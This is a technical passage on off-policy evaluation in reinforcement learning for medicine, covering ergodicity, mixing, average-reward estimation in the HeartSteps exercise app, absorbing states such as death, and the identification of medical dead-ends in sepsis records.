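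They also show that averaging out this noise doesn't always help. In one two-step example, the variance is 0.23 with whole-trajectory weights and 0.32 with state weights, even though the state weights are exactly right. Errors at different steps can partly cancel, and changing the weights can disturb that cancellation. The advantage of state weighting appears over long horizons. They prove that, for ergodic chains and under some further conditions, the variance of the estimated total reward grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$ under whole-trajectory weighting, but can grow no faster than $T^2$ under state weighting.

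When there are too many states to count, analysts have to fit $w$ as a smooth function of the patient's measurements. Liu, Tang and colleagues search for the $w$ whose largest violation of the equation, across the test functions, is as small as possible.

### Where overlap, ergodicity and mixing come in

Replacing $d^{\pi}$ with $w\,d^{b}$ in the derivation requires overlap. If the target policy leads to a state that the doctors' patients never enter, the ratio $w$ divides by zero. The records must therefore contain the states that the target policy would produce, as well as the actions it would take.

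Ergodicity matters when the analyst solves the equation. Liu, Tang and colleagues assume that the target policy has only one stationary distribution, which is true of any ergodic chain. This leaves one solution for $w$, apart from its scale. Under the earlier policy that prevents relapses in well patients but never treats relapsed ones, everyone stays in their starting state. Any division of patients between the two states is therefore stationary, and every choice of $w$ solves the equation. No amount of data would help, because the policy's long-run average is 1 for patients who start well and 0 for the others.

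This step requires only a single recurrent class, not full ergodicity, and some recent work on learning policies assumes still less. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives guarantees for weakly communicating processes, in which some policy can connect any two states, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. But in such a process, a given policy may not have a single average reward to estimate. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) explains that the best average reward is the same from every starting state, while the average of a worse policy may depend on the start.

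Mixing matters when the analyst uses the records in place of the long-run distribution $d^{b}$. *MINT* (2026) gives the standard definition of mixing time:

$$\tau=\min\Big\{t\ge0:\ \max_{s}\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P_b^{\,t}(s'\mid s)-d^{b}(s')\big|\le\tfrac14\Big\}$$

Here $P_b^{\,t}(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of being in $s'$ after $t$ steps from $s$ under the behaviour policy. The mixing time is how long the chain takes from the worst starting state to come within one quarter of its stationary distribution. It is 3 months for the relapsing patients, and 27 months if relapse and recovery are both ten times rarer.

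At the clinic that enrolled patients in relapse and followed them for three months, patients are relapsed at the start of 74% of the recorded months but at the end of only 54%. Liu, Tang and colleagues' equation sets these two shares equal, as they would be in the long run, so it doesn't fit such records.

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this problem by defining the ratio differently. They divide the target policy's long-run share by the share in the finite records themselves, whatever it happens to be. The condition on the weights is then that, after weighting, as many months must begin in each state as end in it. At the clinic, this gives

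$$0.74\,w_R=0.26\times0.1\,w_W+0.74\times0.5\,w_R$$

so a relapsed month gets about 7% of the weight of a well month. The estimate is again 83% of months spent well, although patients were well in only 26% of the recorded months. Three months of records can thus predict the long run, because they contain the right probabilities of moving between states even when the shares of time are wrong. This depends on the Markov assumption and on those probabilities staying constant.

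Wang and colleagues can assume ergodic chains and still object that short records may not have mixed, because an ergodic chain can mix slowly. A chain with a mixing time of 27 months is ergodic, but three months of records from it are far from its stationary distribution. They therefore assume only that, given the current state, each recorded action follows the behaviour policy and each next state follows the transition probabilities. This can be true from the first day of a record. They then calculate a range for the policy's value that allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. Other methods for small data sets still rely on mixing. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is designed for a limited number of trajectories, but it assumes that the dependence between distant steps fades exponentially.

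### What discounting changes

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the relevant distribution is no longer the long-run one. It is the discounted share of time $d^{\pi}_{\gamma}$, in which earlier steps count for more, and it satisfies

$$d^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s')=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Liu, Tang and colleagues point out that this is the stationary distribution of a modified chain, which restarts with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The restarts guarantee a single solution even if the original chain has several recurrent classes. Ergodicity is therefore no longer necessary for finding the ratio, although it still ensures that one long enough record will visit every state.

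Discounting makes the result depend on whether patients start relapsed or well. If doctors always give the drug and $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted share of time in relapse is 23% for patients who start relapsed and 15% for those who start well. With $\gamma=0.99$, the shares are 18% and 16%, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, both approach the long-run share of 17%.

### Predicting a year from 42 days

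Mobile health is much better suited than intensive care to predicting long-run results from short records. Phone apps send people prompts several times a day for months, and outcomes such as walking rise and fall without ending the process. In *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health*, Liao, Klasnja and Murphy (2019) used a 42-day study to estimate how well different policies for sending prompts would work over a year.

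The study was the first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. It was micro-randomised, meaning that the app made a new random choice for each participant at every decision point. Five times a day, the app sent a suggestion to walk with probability 0.6, unless the participant was unavailable, for example because they were driving or already walking. Since the designers set these probabilities, analysts know the behaviour policy exactly, and no unrecorded factor could have influenced who got a suggestion. Both actions were also reasonably likely whenever a participant was available. This design solves the problems of confounding and action overlap, so the trial's main remaining weakness is extrapolation over time.

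The 44 participants were healthy but sedentary adults. The analysis left out seven of them, three because of technical problems and four because they dropped out early. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. The state included recent step counts, location, temperature, time of day and the number of notifications in the past week. Each person had 210 decision points, whereas a full year would have more than 1,800.

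Liao, Klasnja and Murphy chose the average reward because discounting would have neglected most of the year. Even with $\gamma=0.99$, the 200th decision has a weight of only 0.13, and it comes on day 40. Their method doesn't start from the visit ratio. It uses the average-reward version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the next:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_t+Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a\big]=\eta+Q(s,a)$$

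$Q(s,a)$ is now a relative value, the total amount by which future rewards exceed the long-run average $\eta$ if the process starts with action $a$ in state $s$.

The example of the relapsing patients shows how the equation works. If they always take the drug in relapse, they average 0.83 points a month, and starting well rather than relapsed adds 1.67 points in total. A well patient earns 0.17 more than the average this month but has a 10% chance of losing the 1.67-point advantage, an expected loss of 0.17 that cancels the gain. A relapsed patient earns 0.83 less than the average but has a 50% chance of gaining 1.67 points, an expected gain of 0.83 that cancels the shortfall. The amounts cancel in both states only if the average is 0.83.

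For the same reason, the long-run average can approximate the average over a single year. The starting state changes the total by at most 1.67 points, so it changes the monthly average by at most 0.14 over one year and 0.014 over ten. In general, the gap between the average over $t$ steps and the long-run average shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and it takes longer to close if the chain mixes slowly.

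Irreducibility, the requirement that the chain can reach every state from every other, makes $\eta$ the same for every starting state and ensures that only one value of $\eta$ solves the equation. The practical drawback is that the state can't include anything permanent about a person, such as a genetic profile. Nobody moves from one genetic profile to another, so including it would split the chain into groups of states that can't be reached from one another. Liao, Klasnja and Murphy also give a version in which the average can depend on such permanent characteristics.

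They estimate $\eta$ and $Q$ together by regression. They first fit a regression that predicts the difference between the two sides of the equation from the current state and action, which removes the random variation in what happens next. They then choose $\eta$ and $Q$ to make the predicted difference as small as possible. Minimizing the squared difference at each recorded step directly would bias the result, because that difference still includes the random variation.

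Longer records make this estimate more precise. If the random variation $\sigma_0^2$ is the same in every state, the variance with $n$ people and $T$ steps each is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{nT}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\bar d_T(s,a)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the long-run share of steps with that state and action under the target policy, and $\bar d_T(s,a)$ is their share in the records. Evaluating a policy that differs from the recorded one therefore takes more data, by an amount that again depends on the visit ratio. For the relapsing patients, the expectation is 1.15 when the records represent the long run, so evaluating the always-treat policy takes only 15% more data than evaluating the doctors' own coin flips.

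In simulations with 25 or 40 people and 25 to 75 decisions each, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. The simulated process satisfied the method's assumptions, so the simulations tested the method's statistics but not whether real people's behavior satisfies those assumptions.

Liao, Klasnja and Murphy compared three policies for HeartSteps. The estimated average reward was 2.962 for sending no suggestions, 3.127 for sending one whenever the participant was available, and 3.155 for sending one only at home or at work. They translate the difference between the last policy and no suggestions into about 22% more steps, or 55 extra steps per half hour. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.016 to 0.402 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly from 2% fewer steps to 49% more. The interval for the difference between the two policies that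 send suggestions runs from −0.161 to 0.217.

The data therefore provide some evidence that sending suggestions at home and work increases walking, but they are also consistent with no effect. They are too limited to show whether this works better than sending a suggestion at every opportunity. This uncertainty is unsurprising with 37 people. About 44% of the available decision points were at home or work, so if the two policies are equally effective, the selective one would achieve the same result with fewer than half as many interruptions.

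These intervals account for the small number of participants but not for changes over the year. Nobody in the data had used the app for more than 42 days, so the prediction for month ten assumes that a person in a given state will respond as they did in the first six weeks. Liao, Klasnja and Murphy warn that this assumption is likely to fail if the state leaves out how engaged people are or how burdensome the prompts have become. The count of recent notifications captures some of this, and they recommend collecting more such information through sensors and questionnaires. But habituation that takes months to develop would not appear in a 42-day study.

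Liao, Qi and colleagues later developed a doubly robust estimator, which combines the relative values with the visit ratio so that only one of the two has to be correct. Both still rely on constant transition probabilities, so the estimator gives no protection if people's responses change.

### When part of the state is hidden

If a person's mood affects how they respond to a prompt and the app doesn't record it, the recorded states are no longer Markov. Hu and Wager (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, show that mixing can partly make up for the missing information. If the whole process, including its hidden part, forgets its past quickly, then only recent decisions matter much for today's outcome. They therefore weight each outcome by the current decision and the $k$ before it:

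$$\hat V_k=\frac{1}{n(T-k)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k}\rho_{i,t-j}\Big)\,r_{i,t}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t-j}$ is the action ratio for person $i$ at step $t-j$. Setting $k$ too low leaves bias from earlier decisions, and setting it too high brings back the exploding weights. Suppose each step multiplies the influence of the past by at most $e^{-1/t_0}$, and no action ratio exceeds $e^{\zeta}$. Hu and Wager prove that the bias is at most proportional to $e^{-k/t_0}$, while their upper bound on the variance grows roughly as $e^{\zeta k}/(n(T-k))$. If $e^{-1/t_0}$ is 0.6 and the doctors flip coins, adding one more decision to the window cuts the bias bound by 40% and about doubles the variance bound. If $e^{-1/t_0}$ is 0.96, the variance bound still about doubles, but the bias bound falls by only 4%.

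One test of the method used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Each record covered ten days in hourly steps, with insulin injected at random in 30% of hours. The analyst could see blood glucose and physical activity but not food intake. The target policy was to inject insulin whenever glucose reached 125. The most accurate window length $k$ rose from 8 to 11 as the number of patients grew from 100 to 900, because more data made longer windows practical. Using no weights, or weighting only the current decision, gave larger errors.

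The simulation offered more favourable conditions than a clinic would. Hu and Wager discarded the first 50 hours of each record so that the process could settle, and their theory likewise assumes that the records begin in the stationary distribution. They also require that treatment doesn't depend on the hidden variables. A micro-randomised trial guarantees this, but it may not hold in ordinary hospital records.

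For an app like HeartSteps, the method would help most with hidden influences that fade quickly. For a policy that always sends a suggestion, each recorded suggestion multiplies the weight by $1/0.6$. Weights can reach 165 with a window of two days, or ten decisions, and 58 million with a window of one week, so the method could not account for irritation that builds up over a month.

### How slow mixing limits the estimates

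Slow mixing also makes estimation harder when analysts can see the whole state. In *A maximum-entropy approach to off-policy evaluation in average-reward MDPs*, Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2020) studied ergodic processes in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. They derived an upper bound on the error of an estimate made from a single record of $T$ steps. The bound doesn't depend on a planning horizon or discount factor. It is proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt{T}$, where $\kappa$ measures how slowly the behaviour policy's chain mixes. If $\kappa$ is ten times larger, the record must be 100 times longer to keep the same bound.

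Slow mixing also allows the visit ratio to become very large. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) gives the example of a simple queue. If the target policy increases the load from 50% to 60% of capacity, each additional person waiting multiplies the ratio by 1.2, so the ratio has no upper limit. Earlier guarantees for doubly robust methods assumed such a limit. Mehrabi and Wager assume only that very large ratios are rare, and they cap the estimated ratio at a level that rises with the length of the record.

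They then prove that mixing and overlap of actions are enough to ensure this weaker condition. If we start from the doctors' long-run distribution and follow the target policy for $k$ steps, no state can become more than $e^{\zeta k}$ times as common as before, because each action is at most $e^{\zeta}$ times as likely under the target policy as under the doctors' policy. By then, the distribution is also within $e^{-k/t_0}$ of the target policy's own long-run distribution. States with huge ratios can therefore make up only a small part of the total, and faster mixing makes that part smaller.

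The theorems of Hu and Wager and of Mehrabi and Wager give the rate at which the error shrinks as records get longer. The table uses these rates to show how many times as much data it would take to halve the typical error. It covers processes in which doctors flip a coin between two treatments and the target policy always picks one, so that $e^{\zeta}=2$.

| What the analyst can rely on | Past fades to 0.6 per step | Past fades to 0.96 per step |
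|---|---|---|
| Whole state recorded, visit ratio has a fixed limit | 4 | 4 |
| Whole state recorded, only mixing and action overlap | 5 | 260,000 |
| Part of the state hidden, only mixing and action overlap | 10 | 520,000 |

These figures are worst cases, and those for fully recorded states also assume good estimates of the ratio and the relative values. The relapsing patients belong in the first row, because a chain with two regularly visited states can't produce unlimited ratios. Hu and Wager proved that no estimator can improve on the figures in the second and third rows for the hardest problems of these kinds.

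Analysts rarely know which column applies to their data. *MINT* notes that mixing time is hard to estimate from trajectories. For the same reason, Hu and Wager choose $k$ by comparing the confidence intervals for different window lengths. In the slower version of the relapse example, 79% of patients who start well have no relapse in two years, so their records contain no information about how long a relapse lasts.

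## Death and other states that cannot be left

Long-run averages are much less useful in intensive care, where patients can die, than for an exercise app. Suppose the reward is one point for each step a patient is alive, and the risk of death per step is 1% under one treatment and 2% under another. Patients survive an average of 100 steps under the first treatment and 50 under the second. But every patient eventually dies, so the long-run average reward is zero under both.

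| Steps since admission | Expected points, 1% risk | Expected points, 2% risk | Points per step, 1% risk | Points per step, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 43.4 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

State weighting fails for the same reason. Everyone eventually dies, so the long-run visit ratio is 1 for death and undefined (zero divided by zero) for every state in which a doctor could still treat the patient.

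This argument from irreversibility is sound, but it rules out only one measure of success. The expected totals, which settle at 100 and 50, rank the treatments correctly. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that theorists met the same problem in policies with equal long-run averages and introduced a tie-breaker called the bias. A policy's bias is the total amount by which its rewards exceed its long-run average. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that if two policies have the same average, the one with the larger bias eventually pulls ahead in total reward and stays ahead. When every policy's average is zero, the bias equals the total reward. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) uses this fact in one of its proofs.

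### Survival and death as separate endings

Treatment also affects whether a hospital stay ends in discharge or death. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, calculated the size of this effect in ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 patient records. The benchmark has 716 patient conditions, the usual 25 doses, and two absorbing states, survival and death. Gross used a model checker, which computes exact probabilities from a model instead of estimating them from samples, and found that survival ranges from 63.3% to 87.5% over all possible policies.

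Analysts can therefore still distinguish between policies when there are absorbing states, provided they look at which of those states patients reach. But the range is exact only for the model, whose transition probabilities come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The benchmark's designers warn against using it to draw medical conclusions.

Analysts also have to decide which states count as final. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, treat the last point of a patient's record as absorbing, with no reward afterwards. Death is absorbing, but a discharged patient can relapse at home or return to hospital. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), which used records of 47,144 stays, warns that a reward for pain relief alone could favour treatments associated with death after discharge.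 The AI Clinician's 90-day survival reward covers some of these later deaths, but it also counts deaths unrelated to the doses.

*medR* (2026) objects to rewarding survival alone, because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite good care. Policies trained on that reward agreed less with the treatment that survivors had received. This is weak evidence against the reward, since a policy that improved on the clinicians would also disagree with them. Luck also matters less when analysts evaluate a fixed policy, because its effects average out over enough patients.

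### Treating successive patients as one process

When a patient dies or goes home, the hospital admits another. Learning software likewise starts a new attempt, or episode, when the last one ends. Huang proves that an endless series of episodes has exactly one stationary distribution under any policy, provided it meets two conditions:

- Homogeneity: the next episode begins with the same probabilities however the last one ended and whatever action the policy takes at that point.
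- Finiteness: under every policy, episodes are certain to end and have a finite average length.

The proof shows that the process meets two requirements for an ergodic chain. First, the process can get from any state that patients can reach under the policy to any other within two stays. For example, a patient in septic shock eventually reaches the end of the stay, and since every stay begins in the same way, the next patient may develop a mild fever. Second, the expected time to return to a state is finite. Every new stay has the same chance of including septic shock, so the expected number of stays until the next case is finite, and the average length of a stay is also finite.

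These steps establish a stationary distribution but don't guarantee that the process converges to it. If every stay lasted exactly 14 steps, a bed would have a newly admitted patient only every 14 steps. Huang shows that the process converges if two possible lengths of stay have no common factor above 1, such as 14 and 15. Real stays vary enough for this. For tasks whose episode lengths don't, Huang inserts an optional one-step pause before an episode, so that an episode that can last $n$ steps can also last $n+1$. The pause has no reward and doesn't change the value of any policy. In one simulated robot task, the distribution of states cycled forever without pauses. With random pauses nearly as long as an average episode, it settled after about three episode lengths.

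Now suppose that a hospital bed stands empty for one step after each death and then goes to a new patient. With a 1% risk of death per step, the bed holds a living patient for an average of 100 out of every 101 steps, or 99.0% of the time. With a 2% risk, the figure is 98.0%. The treatments no longer tie, but doubling a patient's life expectancy looks like a gain of one percentage point, because a new patient replaces each one who dies.

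Another of Huang's theorems recovers the difference:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]}_{\text{reward per patient}}=\underbrace{\eta}_{\text{reward per step}}\times\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[T]}_{\text{average length of a cycle}}$$

Multiplying 100/101 by 101 steps gives 100 again, and multiplying 50/51 by 51 steps gives 50. Leaving out this multiplication can reverse a ranking, as in the following example.

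| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 75% |
| Average stay of survivors | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Average stay of patients who die | 30 steps | 6 steps |
| Average stay of all patients | 14 steps | 9 steps |
| Survivors per 1,000 steps of bed time | 57 | 83 |

Policy B produces more survivors per step only because the patients it fails to save die sooner and free their beds. A hospital would have some reason to care about survivors per step if patients were dying for lack of a bed. Otherwise it should compare survival per patient, which favours policy A.

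The stationary distribution still describes the hospital, not any one patient. Huang acknowledges that the theorem shifts attention from a single decision problem to the repeated process of learning it. This makes sense for software, since the same program goes through every episode, but a patient goes through only one.

Finiteness is easy to accept for intensive care because every stay ends, but homogeneity is harder to accept. A patient discharged too early may come back sicker, so the next admission depends on the last treatment. A policy that keeps patients longer can fill the ward, and doctors may then admit only the most urgent cases. The mix of admissions also changes with seasons and epidemics.

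One reviewer of Huang's paper suspected that experts already knew the results implicitly, and another pointed out that earlier work had joined the end of one episode to the start of the next. The theorem is still useful because it shows that ergodicity can hold in processes that end. Huang argues that the assumption is more doubtful for a process that never restarts, because it requires something in the process to keep recurring. For example, someone who uses an exercise app for a year may never again be as curious about it as in the first week.

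### Evaluating processes that end

Analysts can also avoid the restart and count what happens before the ending. Li, Li and Wu (2023), in *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs*, object that it isn't always natural to treat short episodes of varying length as independent steps from an ergodic chain. They take each patient's whole trajectory as one item of data. Their central quantity is the occupancy measure $c^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected number of steps a patient spends in state $s$ receiving treatment $a$ before the stay ends. It satisfies

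$$c^{\pi}(s',a')=\pi(a'\mid s')\Big[d_0(s')+\sum_{s,a}c^{\pi}(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\Big]$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and the sum leaves out the absorbing state. A patient is in state $s'$ either because the stay began there or because the patient has just moved there. Multiplying each count by its expected reward and adding up gives the policy's value.

Minimax weight learning estimates the ratio $w(s,a)=c^{\pi}(s,a)/c^{b}(s,a)$, where $c^{b}$ is the occupancy measure in the records. Like state weighting, it finds the weights with test functions, but it doesn't need the clinicians' treatment probabilities, which is an advantage with hospital records.

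Suppose that ill patients have a 1% risk of death per step with a drug and a 3% risk without it, and doctors flip a coin at each step. The overall risk is 2%, so patients live 50 steps on average, 25 with the drug and 25 without. The target policy always gives the drug. Its patients each start ill once and remain alive with probability 0.99 per step, so the equation becomes

$$25w=1+0.99\times25w$$

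This gives $w=4$ for steps with the drug and $w=0$ for steps without it. The estimated survival is $4\times25=100$ steps, which is correct.

The method allows one absorbing state, which earns no reward. A stay that may end in death or discharge still fits if the analyst merges the two into "stay over" and pays the reward for survival on the last step. Instead of ergodicity, Li and colleagues make these assumptions:

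- The expected time to the end of a stay has a finite upper limit that holds for every starting state, treatment and policy.
- The ratio $w$ has an upper limit, so the records contain everything the target policy would do, and not too rarely.
- Very long stays are exponentially rare under the behaviour policy. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda_0T}]$ is finite for some $\lambda_0>0$.
- The test functions include the target policy's true value function.

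With $m$ patients, each followed for at most $H$ steps, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V-V)^2\big]\le C\Big(e^{-2\lambda_0H}+\frac{(\ln m)^3}{m}\Big)+8\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best available weights violate the equation, and $C$ is a constant. The first term comes from cutting off long stays. In the coin-flip example, it shrinks by about 4% for each further step of follow-up. The second term comes from the limited number of patients, and increasing that number from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the term by about three quarters. Neither term grows exponentially with the length of a stay. But the value of $C$ is unspecified, so a hospital cannot use the bound to calculate a margin of error.

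Short follow-up can make the estimate less reliable than the formula suggests. If the records in the example stop after 10 steps, the weight rises to about 22 and the estimate is still 100 steps. However, 90% of that predicted survival lies beyond the tenth step, where there are no data, so the prediction depends on the risk staying at 1%. With 1,000 patients, the estimate also depends on about 46 deaths among those taking the drug instead of 250, which raises the standard error from about 6 steps to 15.

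Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger within a grid of 25 squares. They used 15,000 to 50,000 recorded trips, and the behaviour policy was a mixture of the target policy and another trained policy. The method had much smaller errors than importance weighting. Its errors were even smaller than those of a plain average over trips made under the target policy, presumably because it pools information about each state from all the trips. Li and colleagues did not test the method on medical records. Their smallest data set was about as large as a typical sepsis cohort, but the taxi's state was fully recorded and the behaviour policy overlapped well with the target policy by design.

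Discounting can imitate an absorbing state only in a special case. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a discount factor $\gamma$ has the same effect as a fixed probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step, whatever the state or action. Li and colleagues note that the equivalence does not hold in general if the chance of ending depends on the state. In medicine that chance also depends on the treatment, and the evaluation has to measure that dependence.

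*Offline Stochastic Shortest Path* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem, in which a policy has to reach a goal at the lowest cost, and gives algorithms for evaluating and learning such policies from past data. Sepsis treatment doesn't fit this problem directly, because patients who die never reach recovery, and an analyst would have to assign a cost to death.

### Medical dead-ends

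A patient's death can become unavoidable hours before it happens. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The patient may live for some time, but every later state is also a dead-end. In a rescue state, the right treatments are certain to lead to recovery, though the wrong ones may not.

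Severe illness is not in itself a dead-end. In Gross's analysis, at least 44% of patients reach severe organ failure under every policy, but only 12.5% die under the best one. At least 32% of all patients must therefore survive severe organ failure under that policy.

Fatemi and colleagues try to identify treatments to avoid, because they consider hospital records too limited to identify the best treatment. They set up two copies of the decision process, both without discounting. One gives a reward of −1 for death and the other a reward of +1 for recovery. Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be the value, in the copy with the death penalty, of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and the best possible care afterwards. They prove that

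$$-Q_D(s,a)=P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)+M_D(s,a)$$

$P_D$ is the probability that the treatment leads straight to a dead-end, $F_D$ is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and $M_D$ is the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck despite the best care. Their sum is the lowest risk of death that doctors can still achieve after giving the treatment. It equals 1 for every treatment if and only if the patient is in a dead-end. $Q_R$, the corresponding value in the copy that rewards recovery, serves as a check.

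They also propose a rule called treatment security. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of causing death or a dead-end at the next step, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. A policy satisfies the rule if $\pi(a\mid s)\le1+Q_D(s,a)$. The safeguard is weak because doctors can still give the dangerous treatment to one patient in five when a much safer one is available. In a dead-end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so no policy can comply.

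#### What the sepsis records showed

Fatemi and colleagues used data from 19,611 sepsis patients, 1,881 of whom died, and kept 20% of all the patients for testing. Neural networks summarized each patient's history and estimated $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ for 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The system raises a red flag on a patient when the median $Q_D$ over the 25 treatments is below −0.25 and the median $Q_R$ is below 0.75. Fatemi and colleagues used the median because the highest estimate might belong to a treatment doctors had rarely tried.

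| Red flag | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| On the treatment given 24 hours before the end | over 12% | 0.6% |
| On the patient's state up to 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| On the patient's state for more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

A looser yellow flag appeared at least once for 20% to 40% of the patients who died, according to MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good* (2021).

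The false-alarm rates are low, but survivors outnumber deaths by more than nine to one. If the 48-hour figures apply to all the test patients, the system flagged about eight who died and five who survived. Those five cannot have been in a dead-end, because they recovered. The threshold also falls well short of the definition of a dead-end. A $Q_D$ of −0.25 means a 25% minimum risk of death, although Fatemi and colleagues expect their networks to understate the risk. In a small simulated grid with known dead-ends, a threshold of −0.7 worked well. They warn that a red flag doesn't prove a dead-end in the mathematical sense and that nobody should use a flag to deny treatment.

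Fatemi and colleagues also examined what happened around the first flag in 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. The two groups' estimated values and organ-failure scores were similar before the flag, then diverged. Doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply four to eight hours before the flag. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that treatment choices may have pushed some patients into dead-ends, and they reject the idea that the groups were inherently different. The data don't support such a firm conclusion, because doctors may have raised the doses in response to signs of decline that are missing from the records.

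Another problem is that the study defines death as the last recorded point when death is imminent, which includes cases where doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw care whenever they think a case is hopeless, the records will show that all such patients die, even if some could have lived. A state may therefore look like a dead-end in the records because nobody tried further treatment, although the definition of a dead-end requires that no treatment would have worked.

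#### Using the worst outcomes instead of the average

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi criticized the original method for relying on expected values, which they considered too optimistic. Killian and Ghassemi had also worked on the original study. The new version estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and averages only the worst share $\alpha$, such as the worst 10%. It also lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data.

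They tested both versions on 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer edition of the same hospital database. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients who died from those who survived, the original method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. The new method gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average, but it also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin, so part of the gain in warning time may come from a more sensitive alarm.

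The improvement probably has little to do with attention to worst cases. The outcome here is either −1 for death or 0 for survival. If a patient's probability of death is $p$, the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes is

$$-\min\!\Big(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a patient with a 4% risk of death gets −0.4, and anyone with a risk of 10% or more gets −1. This rescales the risk of death without adding information, so with exact estimates it could not separate the groups better than $p$ does. The gain must come from better estimates of $p$. Killian and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation, because adding only the penalty for rare treatments to the original method raised its score from 0.66 to 0.77.

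Neither study tested the method at another hospital, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments. The evidence supports using the flags as warnings that a patient is at high risk, but it doesn't establish when a patient became impossible to save or which dose was responsible.

### Whose average counts

Baumann and colleagues warn that an average over many trajectories can mislead someone who will live through only one. The warning seems to apply to an individual patient, who, like the destroyed delivery robot, gains nothing from the success of others after dying. A hospital choosing a policy, however, does face an average over its patients. If 1,000 patients a year each have an 80% chance of survival, and their outcomes are independent, the yearly survival rate will fall within 2.5 percentage points of 80% about 95% of the time.

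When the only possible outcomes are survival and death, a patient who wants to live should also prefer the policy with the higher survival rate, say 80% rather than 75%, as long as both figures apply to patients like them. That condition matters because an average can hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose a new policy raises survival among mild cases from 90% to 95% but lowers it among severe cases from 60% to 52%. If 70% of patients are mild cases, overall survival rises from 81% to 82.1%. If only half are, it falls from 75% to 73.5%.

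A hospital doesn't have to accept this trade-off if its records distinguish mild cases from severe ones. It can use the new policy for mild cases and the old one for the rest, which would give 84.5% survival if 70% of cases are mild. In general, a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a single policy that is best from every starting state, at least when rewards are discounted or every stay is sure to end. Patients' interests therefore conflict only when the state omits a relevant difference between them, or when there are limits outside the model, such as a shortage of beds. Analysts can reveal harm to a subgroup by reporting a policy's value for each kind of starting state as well as the overall average.

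Real disagreement arises when outcomes differ by degree. Suppose one treatment gives every patient five more years of life, while an operation kills 40% of patients immediately and gives the rest ten more years. The operation has the higher average, six years against five, so a health service that wanted to maximize total years of life would choose it. A parent who wants to see a child finish school in three years could reasonably refuse it.

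Restarting the process with new patients doesn't settle this, because the parent still has only one life. Reward ergodicity doesn't help, because both treatments have a long-run average of zero. The average of the worst outcomes does add information here, unlike in the sepsis studies. For the worst-off 40% of patients, that average is five years with the treatment and zero with the operation.

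## Patients and care that change over time

Restarting the process with new patients and waiting for it to settle both require stationarity, meaning that the probabilities of transitions and rewards stay constant over time. If a new antibiotic makes infections easier to survive, the next patient starts a different process from the one that produced the older records. Longer records don't solve this, because averaging over them mixes years with and without the drug.

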